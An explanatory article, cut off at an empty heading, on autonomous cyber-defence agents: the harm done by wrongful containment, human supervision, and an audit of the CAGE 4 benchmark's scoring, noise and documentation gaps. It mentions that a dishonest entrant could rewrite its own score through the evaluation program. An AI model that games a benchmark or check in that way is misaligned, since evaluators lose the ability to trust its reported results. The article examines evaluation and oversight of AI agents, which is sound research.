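# Autonomous cyber-defence agents: evaluation, verification and accountability

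## What autonomous cyber-defence agents do

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is software that chooses and carries out responses to an intrusion into a computer network without a person approving each action. It might disconnect an infected laptop, suspend a stolen account or block traffic from an internet address. Organisations want such software because intruders can do damage before staff have read the first alert. But because the agent doesn't wait for approval, a mistaken response also takes effect before anyone has reviewed it, and some mistakes affect people outside the organisation, such as a hospital's patients or a shop's customers. Buyers, regulators and those outsiders therefore have reason to ask how such an agent can be tested, what can be proved about it, and who is accountable for any harm it causes.

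For years, research on AI in security concentrated on detecting attacks and left the response to people. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature for two policy research centres, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in the United States and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) in Britain. They found five times as many applications in detection as in response. They open with HermeticWiper, destructive software that Russia launched against Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed and named it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later.

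### One intrusion, from first alert to recovery

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology divides security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, places the actions of existing research agents in the last three. Detection means recognising evidence of an intrusion in the network's records. Containment, a large part of response, means limiting an intrusion by cutting something off. Recovery means returning the affected machines and accounts to a state their owners can trust.

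An invented case shows how these fit together. At 9.00 someone signs in to an accounting clerk's account from a machine the clerk has never used. A detector that compares sign-ins with past behaviour raises an alert. In the observing step, the agent receives the alert along with other records, perhaps a list of running programs and a log of connections between machines. A strange sign-in has many innocent explanations, such as a new phone, so the agent may only request more records at first.

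At 9.04 the account starts opening file servers that have nothing to do with the clerk's job. The agent could keep watching, suspend the account, isolate the clerk's laptop or isolate the file servers, and each option has a different downside for the firm. Suppose it suspends the account and isolates the laptop. It then goes back to watching, since the action may have failed or the intruder may hold a second account. It repeats this loop until nothing suspicious remains or a person takes over. Afterwards staff reset the password, wipe the laptop, reinstall its software from a clean copy and reconnect it.

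Microsoft has published a real case with much the same outline. About half an hour after the intruders became active, they used a stolen account to try to encrypt other machines over the network, working from a device that Microsoft's protective software did not cover. The software had already linked the account to the attack and contained it, so the machines it protected were not encrypted. Later that day the intruders tried again with other stolen accounts, and the software contained those too. Microsoft is describing its own product's success, and the software protected only enrolled machines. Still, the case shows why an agent has to keep observing after it acts, because the first containment did not end the intrusion.

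### What each containment action costs

Containment usually interrupts useful work, even when it is the right response. Wrongful containment, which means cutting off something that was never compromised, causes the same disruption without stopping an attack.

| Action | What it cuts off | Cost when right | Cost when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Network traffic to and from the machine | Its user stops work; if it is a server, so does everyone who relies on it | The same outage, plus the time staff spend looking for an intruder who is not there |
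| Suspend an account | Everything the account opens | The owner cannot work until staff restore access | The owner is locked out; if a program uses the account, its scheduled jobs fail |
| Block an internet address | Traffic between the network and that address | Small, unless innocent users share the address | Customers or suppliers behind the address lose the service, often without learning why |
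| Take a service offline | Every user of the service | All users wait, though their data is safer | All users wait for nothing |

Further down the table, more of the harm falls on outsiders. Isolating one clerk's laptop mostly hurts the clerk and the firm, while blocking an IP address that a mobile operator shares among thousands of subscribers hurts people who have no connection with the intrusion and no way to appeal.

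Suppliers have adjusted their products to limit this damage. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes a more granular form of containment for critical machines, based on each machine's role in the network. Microsoft also lets administrators exempt named accounts from automatic containment but advises against it, probably because an attacker who stole an exempt account could keep using it without the software suspending it.

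### Why most alerts are false

How often an agent contains the wrong thing depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose a network records 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious. The detector is very good: it catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It therefore raises 99 correct flags. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless events, which makes about 1,000 false flags. The share of flags that are correct is

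99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09, or about 9%.

An agent that isolated a machine on every flag would be wrong roughly ten times for each time it was right, even though neither error rate looks bad by itself. This is because the base rate, the proportion of all events that are malicious, is only one in ten thousand here.

One remedy is to require more evidence before acting. If a second check passes 99% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about 98 true flags and 10 false ones remain, so roughly 91% of the remaining flags are correct. This calculation assumes that the two checks make errors independently. In practice, both may read the same logs and flag the same unusual but innocent behaviour. Waiting for the second check also gives the intruder more time.

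Whether a 9% probability of compromise is too low to justify isolating a machine depends on the stakes. Isolation is worthwhile when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the machine is compromised, *D* is the damage that isolation would prevent if it is, and *C* is the loss from the outage, which occurs whether or not the machine is compromised. At 9%, *D* has to be more than eleven times *C*. That may well be true for a clerk's laptop during a ransomware attack, but it may not be for a hospital's records server. For the server, the answer depends on whose losses are included in *C*, and an organisation that counts only its own will isolate too readily.

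### Playbooks, agents and the people around them

Automatic response is older than AI agents. Many security teams use playbooks, which are fixed responses written in advance that run when a given alert appears. For example, a playbook may suspend an account that signs in from two continents within an hour. An agent instead selects its response based on what it observes at the time. When two different situations produce the same alert, a playbook treats them identically, while an agent may isolate a machine in one case and keep watching in the other. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also makes an agent harder to check than a playbook, whose actions a manager can predict by reading it.

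Definitions of autonomous cyber defence vary. CSET's edition of the 2023 study defines it as systems that "independently compose and implement safe, proportionate and effective courses of action" without direct human tasking. This requires more than isolating a suspicious laptop. It also makes success part of the definition, so a system whose actions were disproportionate would not qualify. A plainer definition works better for testing and liability, where agents that act badly matter most.

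People can stand in three different relations to the software:

- **Approval.** The software proposes an action and waits until a person accepts or refuses it. Software that always waits in this way is an adviser, and falls outside the definition of an autonomous agent.
- **Supervision.** The agent acts at once while a person watches and can halt it or reverse what it has done.
- **Review.** The agent acts, and people examine the record afterwards, perhaps the next morning or after a complaint.

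The experts whom Lohn and colleagues interviewed wanted operators to be able to redirect or terminate a system, which supervision requires. They also wanted logs of each decision and the reasons for it, which reviewers need. In the future that CSET describes, people design, test and audit the systems instead of assigning or completing individual tasks. The systems take high-stakes decisions without prior approval, but only within authorised bounds. Most of the experts saw partial autonomy as a necessary step towards that future.

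Suspending an account takes seconds, so a human supervisor can often only undo the action after it has happened. According to Microsoft, its software starts containing a device and its user accounts as soon as it detects an attack, and staff can follow the status of whatever it has contained during and after the process. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that people release devices and re-enable accounts once they have dealt with the risk and finished investigating. Until then, the owner of a wrongly suspended account stays locked out. There is disagreement about which actions should wait for approval.

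### Two ways to build an agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent takes actions in a simulated network, and after each step a program returns a number called a reward, which can be negative. The agent's score over a run of *T* steps is the sum of *r*ₜ from *t* = 1 to *T*, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. Training adjusts the agent to increase this score. The result is a learned policy, a rule that maps whatever the agent observes to an action.

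Agents train in a simulator because nobody can rebuild a working network as many times as training requires. Oesch and colleagues note that current methods need thousands, sometimes millions, of rounds, each starting from a known state and played to the end.

The simulator's designer sets the scores that define a good outcome. If the simulator subtracts 1 for each minute that an intruder controls a connected machine and 0.1 for each minute that any machine is cut off, isolation is worthwhile only when the probability of compromise is above 10%, ignoring the chance that the intruder spreads further. An alert that is right 9% of the time would therefore not justify isolation, but it would if the penalty for cutting off a machine were 0.05. Oesch and colleagues suggest letting each organisation adjust such weights, so that a payment-card company could put confidentiality first while another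 firm prioritised keeping its services running. Losses to outsiders affect the score only if someone assigns them a weight.

Cyber defence is harder for a reinforcement learning agent to learn than a board game such as Go, where the player can see the whole board. A defender has only partial observation, because sensors miss some of what happens on the network and sometimes give false reports, either through error or because an intruder has planted false data. Oesch and colleagues put rough figures on this in a simulator. They considered it realistic for a defender to notice an intruder adding a new user 50% of the time, starting a new process 15% of the time and opening a new session 5% of the time. An agent that trains with perfect visibility can learn to rely on signals that it won't get on a real network.

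The number of possible actions grows quickly. Lohn and colleagues give the example of ten computers, each with ten programs, each with ten security settings. An agent could change any of a thousand settings, about three times the number of legal opening moves in Go. Researchers simplify the problem to keep it manageable. The second CAGE challenge, a public contest in a simulated network, offered 158 defensive actions across thirteen computers.

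The other main kind of agent is built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. The agent receives an alert and the surrounding logs as text. It then writes a request to a tool, such as a search of one account's sign-in records, reads the result and writes the next request. If it has a tool that can suspend accounts or isolate machines, it can use that tool to contain an intrusion. It needs no practice runs in a simulator of the particular network, and it can cope with a log format its builders didn't plan for. It can also write an explanation of what it did, although a fluent explanation may not describe what caused the action.

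A language-model agent is limited by partial observation just as much, since it can only read what the sensors recorded. It is harder to tell how it weighs outages against attacks than it is with a reinforcement-learning agent, whose designers wrote those weights down as rewards. The language-model agent's balance comes partly from instructions in ordinary language ("isolate a server only if you are confident") and partly from the model's general training, and nobody can determine a threshold from either.

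### What organisations use at the end of 2026

Automatic isolation is an ordinary commercial feature. Microsoft's documentation lists automatic containment of a suspicious device, which blocks communication with it in both directions, and automatic suspension of a compromised account. According to a practitioner's guide at jeffreyappel.nl, the feature is on by default and can also contain devices that the organisation has never enrolled in the protective software. Such a device may well belong to a visitor or a contractor, so containment can affect outsiders. Suppliers' documentation is good evidence of what a product can do, but much weaker evidence of how often it does it correctly.

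Products sold as AI agents have now reached security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's alerts. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Blackpoint Cyber put on general sale an agent that contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself when its confidence is high. The base-rate example shows why the restriction to high confidence makes sense. Buyers can't tell from the label "AI SOC agent" whether a language model, a trained classifier or a set of rules makes the final decision, so they would do well to ask. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (2026), from November, offers customers a reference architecture, or a design to build from, for "governed, agentic defense". It shows what a large supplier expects its customers to adopt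 rather than what they already use.

Learned policies, by contrast, still seem to be at the research stage. In 2023 Lohn and colleagues concluded that no autonomous cyber defence system was in operational use and that one was years away. They used CSET's demanding definition and mostly studied reinforcement learning, so their finding does not conflict with the sale of products that isolate laptops. A year later Oesch and colleagues wrote that such agents were "still not used in practice". They also described a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that required contractors to show their agents working on part of a real network. Both assessments are old for AI research, but there seems to be no published account of a learned policy defending a working network day to day.

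Cyber-defenders are under pressure to act faster. On 3 December 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported new guidance from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, as AI-driven attacks on government bodies and critical infrastructure became more common.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

A defensive measure can harm outsiders even when humans make every decision. On 20 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, warned of two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI tools. Details had leaked before the planned announcement, and the fix came out a day later. Graphic Online's *Websites taken down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that could not immediately fix their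 systems to consider taking them offline. Agencies in several other countries gave similar advice.

Many organisations followed it. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, reported that several governments had closed sites before the fix was available, and that Nintendo and other companies took services down while they dealt with the flaws. Finland shut its government's public web services. Pages for BBC programmes, including *Doctor Who*, went offline, though the BBC had not yet confirmed that PHP was the reason. The Wikimedia Foundation took down several systems as a precaution, and Graphic Online linked this to some readers losing access to parts of Wikipedia. EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) cites 3,195 user reports during the emergency maintenance, but adds that the foundation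 did not link the outage to that work. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that banks and airlines in Japan took services offline.

Most of this was precaution rather than containment, since the owners were closing systems that an intruder might enter, without evidence that one had. It still affected outsiders in the same way as containment. A resident who needed a council's website that Wednesday had no say in the decision and could do nothing about it.

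It is hard to say whether the closures were worth it. Constantin reported millions of attempts to exploit the flaws by 22 October, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed. The vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency had expected attackers to move much faster, but one security researcher said that his team had built a working attack in under a day. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the profession had overreacted. The absence of known break-ins cannot answer that, because nobody can break into an offline site, and the closures could have either prevented break-ins or been unnecessary. When an agent isolates a single laptop, investigators can at least examine the machine to find out whether the agent was right.

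Baroness Lloyd accounted for the British website closures in the House of Lords on 22 October, saying that their purpose was to protect data (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*).

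## What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed simulator test that many research groups share, and a benchmark score is the number calculated from an agent's results under the test's rules. In a simulator, researchers can run the same scripted attacker against the same artificial network a hundred times, with and without a defender, and count what goes wrong. They can't rerun a real incident such as the PHP emergency to see what would have happened if the websites had stayed online.

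A benchmark score by itself establishes only how well the agent did in those simulated episodes under those rules. Many readers also take it as a measure of skill at defence that would carry over to other networks and attackers. That claim needs evidence that the ranking survives a change of attacker, network or scoring rule. A buyer may go further and treat a high score as a sign that the agent is fit for use, so that a hospital could let it isolate machines overnight. Fitness for use also depends on which mistakes the agent makes and who suffers from them, and a single total can't show either.

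### The CAGE challenges and CybORG

Researchers mostly compare teams of learned defenders on the fourth Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation challenge (CAGE 4). The organisers are a working group of TTCP, a programme through which Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share defence research. The group released the first challenge in 2021, two more in 2022 and the fourth in February 2024.

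All four run on a simulator called CybORG. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) explains that CybORG represents a network as a set of states that change in discrete steps, and that each action has preconditions and effects. The simulator does not run real malware or real operating systems. After acting, an agent receives an observation limited to what its tools could plausibly detect, and is told whether the action succeeded, failed or had an unknown result.

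TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* simulates a military base that controls reconnaissance drones. Five blue agents defend the base. Four guard one security zone each, and the fifth guards three zones at headquarters. The red attacker starts in a contractor's network, which no agent defends and from which it can't be evicted. Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, and the numbers change between episodes so that agents can't memorise one layout. Green agents simulate users on every machine. Their ordinary work has a 1% chance of setting off a false alert, and occasionally one opens a phishing email and lets the attacker in.

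A blue agent takes two steps to analyse a machine or set up a decoy service. Remove, which tries to stop malicious processes, takes three. Restore, which returns the whole machine to a known good state, takes five, and the machine's user cannot work during that time.

### From 500 steps to one number

An episode lasts 500 steps. The blue team starts at zero and can only lose points, so the best possible score is zero. Its score for one episode is

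*S* = −Σ (*W*ₜ + *A*ₜ + *I*ₜ + *R*ₜ), summed from *t* = 1 to 500,

where *W*ₜ is the penalty at step *t* for users who cannot do local work, *A*ₜ the penalty for users who cannot reach a service, and *I*ₜ the penalty when the attacker disrupts a service or a user connects to a compromised one. *R*ₜ is the number of Restores the team orders at that step, at one point each. The README, the document that introduces the challenge to entrants, has tables for the first three terms. Its tables leave out the fourth.

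The penalties depend on where and when something fails. In one operational zone, the team loses 1 point for a failed piece of local work before that zone's mission begins and 10 points during it. When users of the contractor's network cannot reach a service, the team loses 5 points in the opening phase and none once either mission is under way. That may be sensible for a base at war, but it means that for most of an episode the score does not reflect whether these outside users can reach services.

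The official evaluation runs 100 episodes against one scripted attacker and takes the mean score. The evaluation program also prints a standard deviation, as the sample output from TTCP (2024) shows, but only the mean goes on the leaderboard.

### Two defenders that anyone can run

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the simulator, the evaluation program and two learned defenders that later papers use for comparison. The first defender, KEEP, comes from *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) and treats the network as a graph of connected machines. The second, H-MARL Expert, comes from *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) and uses separate learned policies for separate sub-tasks, with a master policy that chooses which of them acts.

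Both defenders scored close to their published results. KEEP averaged −191.34 over four runs of 100 episodes, against a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34, against a published −129.53. A team that did nothing averaged −6,592.68, so on the simulated task, against the standard attacker, KEEP avoided about 97% of the loss an undefended network would suffer and H-MARL Expert avoided about 98%.

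Later researchers compare their agents with KEEP and H-MARL Expert because they can run these two, but other agents have scored higher. KEEP came fifth of fourteen in the 2024 contest, and none of the four teams above it released its code or trained weights. H-MARL Expert appeared after the contest, and its score would have placed third.

### Orders that the simulator discards

According to the README, agents "must wait until their action is completed" before launching another. CybORG does not enforce this. If an agent receives a new order in the middle of a five-step Restore, the simulator discards the order without an error message and records that the agent slept. The maintainers intended the simulator to ignore such orders, but if the discarded order was a Restore, it still deducts a point from the team's score, as if the order had run.

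KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their developers wrote code that reads a "busy" flag in the simulator's raw output. When Rice and colleagues switched that code off, KEEP's score fell by 99.58 points and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136.43 to −282.41. H-MARL Expert's entire loss came from penalties for Restores that never ran. Its agents carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes with the code on or off, so the lower score did not reflect a worse defence of the simulated network.

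A newcomer can easily make this mistake, because the observation documented for learning agents omits the flag. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) is a likely example. It tested a language-model defender on CAGE 4 without giving it the option to sleep. Of the 499 decisions logged in one episode, Rice and colleagues point to a cluster of 101 in which the agent typically noted that a decoy was still in progress and ordered an analysis anyway. CybORG would have discarded any of these orders that reached a busy agent.

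The discarded orders matter most for research on oversight, because a supervisor's order can arrive at any moment. The auditors built a simple supervising program that knew where the attacker was and ordered a Restore on compromised machines, leaving at least 32 steps between its orders to any one agent. They tested sending each order immediately and waiting until the agent was idle. They used the standard attacker and Wrecker, a scripted attacker that concentrates on disrupting services.

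| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Orders carried out when sent at once (Wrecker) | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Orders carried out when held until idle (Wrecker) | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Points gained per episode by waiting, standard attacker | 25.3 | 27.6 |
| Points gained per episode by waiting, Wrecker | 172.7 | 316.3 |

The auditors initially misread their own data because they had not noticed that the simulator discarded many of the supervisor's orders when agents were busy, and applied a penalty for them anyway. The supervisor seemed to recover 48.7% of the extra damage that Wrecker did to KEEP's network but only 14.0% on H-MARL's, so the auditors concluded that the hierarchical design was harder to direct. When the supervisor held its orders until the agents were idle, the figures rose to 67.3% and 58.7%, with overlapping margins of error. The original gap had arisen mostly because H-MARL's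 agents were busier. Against the standard attacker, H-MARL did 24.3 points worse with a supervisor that sent orders immediately than with no supervisor, while a supervisor that waited made no detectable difference. A researcher who saw only the first of these two results could have wrongly concluded that human oversight does harm.

Some of the gain from waiting arose because the supervising program sent nothing for 32 steps after a lost order, as a person might who believed the order had gone through. A supervisor who tried again immediately would have lost less. On KEEP, holding an order until the agent was free, as a well-designed control screen might, worked about as well as waiting, but on H-MARL it lost about 30 points. No human supervisors took part, and a human would not have known exactly where the attacker was, as the program did.

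### Where the 50.89 points come from

Rice and colleagues ran both defenders on the same 100 starting scenarios, and H-MARL Expert scored 50.89 points higher. The gap is less clearly a difference in skill once the penalty for Restores is counted separately.

| Points lost per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore charges | 77.46 | 37.20 | 40.26 |
| Everything else | 109.86 | 99.23 | 10.63 |
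| Total | 187.32 | 136.43 | 50.89 |

About four-fifths of the gap comes from the penalty that the README's tables omit. The remaining 10.63 points come from all the penalties the tables do list, which are for interrupted work, unreachable services and damage by the attacker. Each defender's mean has a standard error of five or six points, so a difference of 10.63 points could well be chance.

If *c* is the price of one Restore and both defenders behave as they did, the gap between them is

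10.63 + 40.26 × *c*.

At the actual penalty of 1 per Restore, this gives a difference of 50.89 points. With no penalty the two would be nearly level, and with a penalty of 2 they would be about 91 points apart. This arithmetic does not explain why KEEP restores twice as often, and an agent trained under a different penalty would also behave differently.

Penalising Restores is reasonable, because wiping a machine has drawbacks beyond the few minutes when nobody can use it. The organisers did so openly in the second challenge. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) gives the scoring formula, which takes off 1 point for each Restore, 1 for each server the attacker fully controls at each step, and 10 each time the attacker disrupts the operational server. Entrants could see the penalty and plan for it. A CAGE 4 entrant who relied on the README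 would have known only that users lose working time during a Restore, and might reasonably have restored machines more freely.

### How much of a score is luck

KEEP's learned policy assigns a probability to each action and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Computers generate random draws from a starting number called a seed, so reusing the seed reproduces the draws. The CAGE 4 evaluation fixes the seed for the simulated network but not for the defender's choices, so the same command can return different scores. A two-episode test scored −196.5 on the first run and −181 on the second.

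To find out how much this matters, Rice and colleagues ran each of the 100 episodes several times with fresh draws. Scores for the same episode had a standard deviation of 59.39 points. Differences in difficulty between episodes accounted for a standard deviation of only 21.03. Variances are squared standard deviations, so the share due to KEEP's own draws is

59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) ≈ 3,527 / 3,969 ≈ 88.9%.

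The margin of error around that share is wide, from 71.6% to 99.8%, because a few erratic episodes contribute much of the variation. Without the five most erratic episodes, the share is still 72.0%.

Averaging over 100 episodes reduces the noise but does not remove it. The standard error of KEEP's mean is √3,969 / √100, or about 6.3 points. The first and second entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard scored −113.81 and −118.46, a difference of 4.65 points. If both were about as noisy as KEEP, the standard error of that difference would be √2 × 6.3, or about 8.9 points, and a repeat of the contest could easily reverse their order. Nobody can check how noisy they were, because the leaderboard does not report the spread of scores and neither team released its agent. The gap of 50.89 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is far too large to be noise of this kind.

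The second challenge handled this better. Its organisers ran 1,000 episodes for each combination of attacker and episode length and published 95% confidence intervals.

A version of KEEP that always takes its most probable action, which a developer might use to remove the noise, scored −552.22, about three times the usual loss. The random choices are therefore part of what makes the policy work, and anyone quoting a KEEP score has to say which version produced it.

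Chance in training also affects the score. After repairing some faults in the training program, Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from scratch with three seeds, stopping each run after the same amount of training. The three agents scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. Only the last matched the released version, and two of the three were still changing when training stopped. One of the faults was that all 25 training environments shared a single seed, so each training run learned from only one network layout, although the organisers had randomised the layouts to encourage robust agents. It is not known how the released weights were produced.

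### Which Restores were right

Restoring a clean machine is the closest thing in CAGE 4 to wrongful containment, because the user loses the machine for five steps with no loss to the attacker. The share of an agent's Restores that land on compromised machines should matter more to a buyer than its total score. For KEEP, that share is 45.6% or 71.6%, depending on what counts as correct.

The lower figure uses the true state of the simulation. A Restore counts as correct if the attacker was on the machine just before the Restore finished. KEEP carries out about 77 Restores per episode, and by this standard roughly 42 of them are on clean machines. KEEP still does much better than guessing, since the attacker is on only 18.9% of the machines the blue team guards, averaged over time.

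For the higher figure, the auditors asked only whether KEEP had seen an alert about the machine since last cleaning it. This is a weak test of whether the agent had grounds to act, because users set off false alerts and an old alert counts until somebody cleans the machine. In related runs against the standard attacker, 38% of the guarded machines had such an alert at any given time, and the attacker was on only 28.5% of those. An agent could score well on this measure by restoring any machine with an alert.

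Small timing details can invalidate either figure. Rice and colleagues first read each machine's state after the Restore had wiped it, so every successful Restore looked like a mistake and KEEP's measured accuracy was below 1%.

Accuracy does not guarantee a better score either. When the supervising program could intervene without limit, 65.2% of the Restores were on compromised machines. Even when every order was held until the agents were idle, the score differed from KEEP's by no more than noise, because the charges for the extra Restores were about as large as the points they recovered. The benchmark rewards the total score, although an outsider whose machine goes down would care about accuracy.

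### One scripted attacker against another

All the leaderboard scores were measured against a single attacker. Against a different attacker, Wrecker, KEEP and H-MARL Expert both lost about six times as much on the same 100 starting scenarios. KEEP's average score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65, and H-MARL's fell from −136.43 to −842.76. H-MARL stayed ahead, but for different reasons, because Restore charges fell from 41.4% to 6.6% of KEEP's loss and from 27.3% to 4.9% of H-MARL's.

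Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight other scripted attackers, and it did better against seven of them than against the standard one, so the standard attacker isn't unusually easy to defend against. Wrecker, like the rest, follows fixed rules and learns nothing about its opponent. Attackers that search for a particular defender's weaknesses are a harder test.

Rankings can also change with the attacker. In the second challenge, Kiely and colleagues tested entries over 100 steps against B-line, which has prior knowledge of the network and heads straight for the operational server, and Meander, which explores one subnet at a time. Against B-line, the entry listed first lost about 14 points and the entry listed second lost about 11. Against Meander, the first lost about 17 and the second about 19. The confidence intervals don't overlap in either case, so the reversal isn't due to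 chance, and neither entry can be called the more skilled defender without specifying the attacker.

### What published tables leave out

Rice and colleagues then read five published comparisons: the CAGE 4 leaderboard and four 2026 papers that test new defenders or new attackers. They checked each for four disclosures that a reader needs before comparing two scores, and found that none of the five provides all four in full.

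| Disclosure | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Which version of the agent ran | One paper retrained KEEP and got −202.34. The number alone cannot show whether the retrained agent is worse or the draw was unlucky. |
| How the evaluators sampled, and the spread | A "±" may describe variation between single episodes or between averages of 500, and the first can be more than ten times the second. |
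| What they scored, on which scenario | One paper's seven-agent team appears in the same table as defenders from the standard five-agent scenario. |
| Which attacker the agent faced | The leaderboard page does not name its attacker, though the README does. |

Missing details can make a new method look better than it is. The paper on HC-MARL, a new defender, reports a score of −131.6 for HC-MARL and −181.62 for H-MARL. The H-MARL score is for a weaker variant, and the published score for H-MARL Expert is −129.53, slightly better than HC-MARL's. The paper on another defender, ACDZero, reports a recovery accuracy of 71% for ACDZero and 61% for KEEP, but doesn't define what counted as correct. KEEP's accuracy can be below 61% or above 71% depending on the definition, so these figures are little evidence that ACDZero is more accurate.

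The auditors also ask researchers to state whether they counted the orders an agent gave or the actions it carried out. Researchers could report most of what the auditors ask for in a paragraph.

### What the scoring rule teaches an agent

In reinforcement learning, developers usually judge an agent by the same reward they trained it on. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) instead trained agents on different rewards and judged them all by the number of machines the attacker held.

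The usual method of counting compromised machines only at the end of each step misses some intrusions. If the attacker compromises a machine and the defender cleans it within the same step, the network looks untouched when the simulator calculates the reward. Bates and colleagues therefore counted compromised machines both during and at the end of each step and used the larger number.

Researchers compared the standard dense rewards, which assign values to many different events, with sparse rewards, which assign values to very few. One sparse reward gives the agent a point for every step in which no machine is compromised. In Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator with networks of 2 to 50 machines, agents trained on the best sparse reward allowed an average of 2.00 compromised machines, against 6.21 for the most elaborate dense reward. In MiniCAGE, a faster version of the second CAGE challenge,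 the advantage was much smaller (1.29 against 1.41), and the confidence intervals overlapped slightly.

Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards by default, partly because they say these produce lower-risk agents. Their MiniCAGE results don't fully support that claim about risk. In the worst 5% of cases, agents trained on the sparse reward allowed 3.11 compromised machines, compared with 2.02 for agents trained on the standard reward. The sparsely trained agents also let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03. But they used Restore more sparingly, although nothing penalised it, and the attacker gained full control of operational machines 0.33 times per episode, compared with 8.12. Which agent is better depends on whether the owner fears a stopped factory more than an intruder with wide access. The sparse reward may also have succeeded partly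 because each simulated episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network.

Turn order also made a large difference. Simulators normally have the attacker and defender move in a fixed order. When Bates and colleagues randomised the order in Yawning Titan, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice running, the average number of compromised machines rose from 0.90 to 4.50 with the best sparse reward and from 5.65 to 13.24 with the elaborate dense reward. Real attackers don't take turns, so scores from a fixed order are probably too optimistic.

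Other researchers have used a language model to choose the weights. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), the model rewrote the rewards of a different simulator, Cyberwheel, to make the defender more proactive. The researchers then compared how the resulting agents acted against ordinary, stealthy and aggressive attackers. Comparing actions as well as total scores is sensible because a small change in a weight can turn an agent that sets up decoys into one that mostly waits.

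Reading an agent's record step by step can reveal wasted actions that its total score doesn't show. KEEP carries out about 103 Removes per episode, and Rice and colleagues found the attacker on the machine in only 24.1% of them, not far above the 18.9% expected from picking guarded machines at random. The scoring doesn't penalise a Remove, so these misses hardly affect the total. Kiely and colleagues examined the behaviour of the entries in the second challenge as well as their scores. They found that agents built on the same kind of algorithm had learned different strategies, and that an agent's strategy varied with the attacker it faced.

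### What the benchmark still does well

CAGE 4 remains useful for its intended purpose. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues write in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that they designed it to test how well teams of learning agents defend an enterprise network. Agents that have learned the task outscore those that have not by thousands of points. The scoring also penalises defenders for interrupting users, which a test that counted only intrusions would miss. The organisers published the code, which made it possible to find its faults. Defence Science and Technology Group, the Australian agency that helps to run the challenges, describes the aim as supporting practical demonstrations of autonomous cyber operations. This is a research goal, and a good score was never meant to certify a product.

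The maintainers have dealt with parts of the problem but do not seem to have published a reply to the audit, which appeared on 11 November 2026. In April 2024 they confirmed that the simulator ignores orders to a busy agent by design. When a user reported that it tracked the penalty for Restores inconsistently, they said they would probably revise the documentation and leave the code alone, since changing it would spoil later comparisons between agents. The README's reward tables still omitted the penalty in the October 2025 version that Rice and colleagues audited. A related report from February 2025, that the simulator also penalises invalid actions, had no answer by October 2026. Another unanswered report says that the evaluation program adds up rewards passed on by the entrant's own code, so a dishonest entrant could rewrite its score, though there is no evidence that anyone has.

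Freezing the code is defensible because changing the penalty for Restores would make new results incomparable with older ones. The maintainers could still list the existing penalty.

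## Whether simulator results hold on working networks

Even a fully documented CAGE 4 score would only measure how an agent performs on a simulated network that runs no real software. On a working network, commands fail, logs arrive late and staff restart machines without asking. Researchers call the difference between an agent's performance in a simulator and on a working network the sim-to-real gap.

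In November 2025, 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments held an online workshop on what makes a good simulator for training cyber-defenders. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the Alan Turing Institute, draws on that workshop to divide the gap between simulators and real networks into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, with its machines, users and attackers, and the real one. The modelling gap comes from how designers turn a network into a learning problem by deciding what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how time passes and what earns a reward.

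Even if a team copied a hospital's network exactly, which would remove most of the virtualisation gap, it could still train a poor defender if the reward left out the pharmacy's server.

### Where simulators and networks differ

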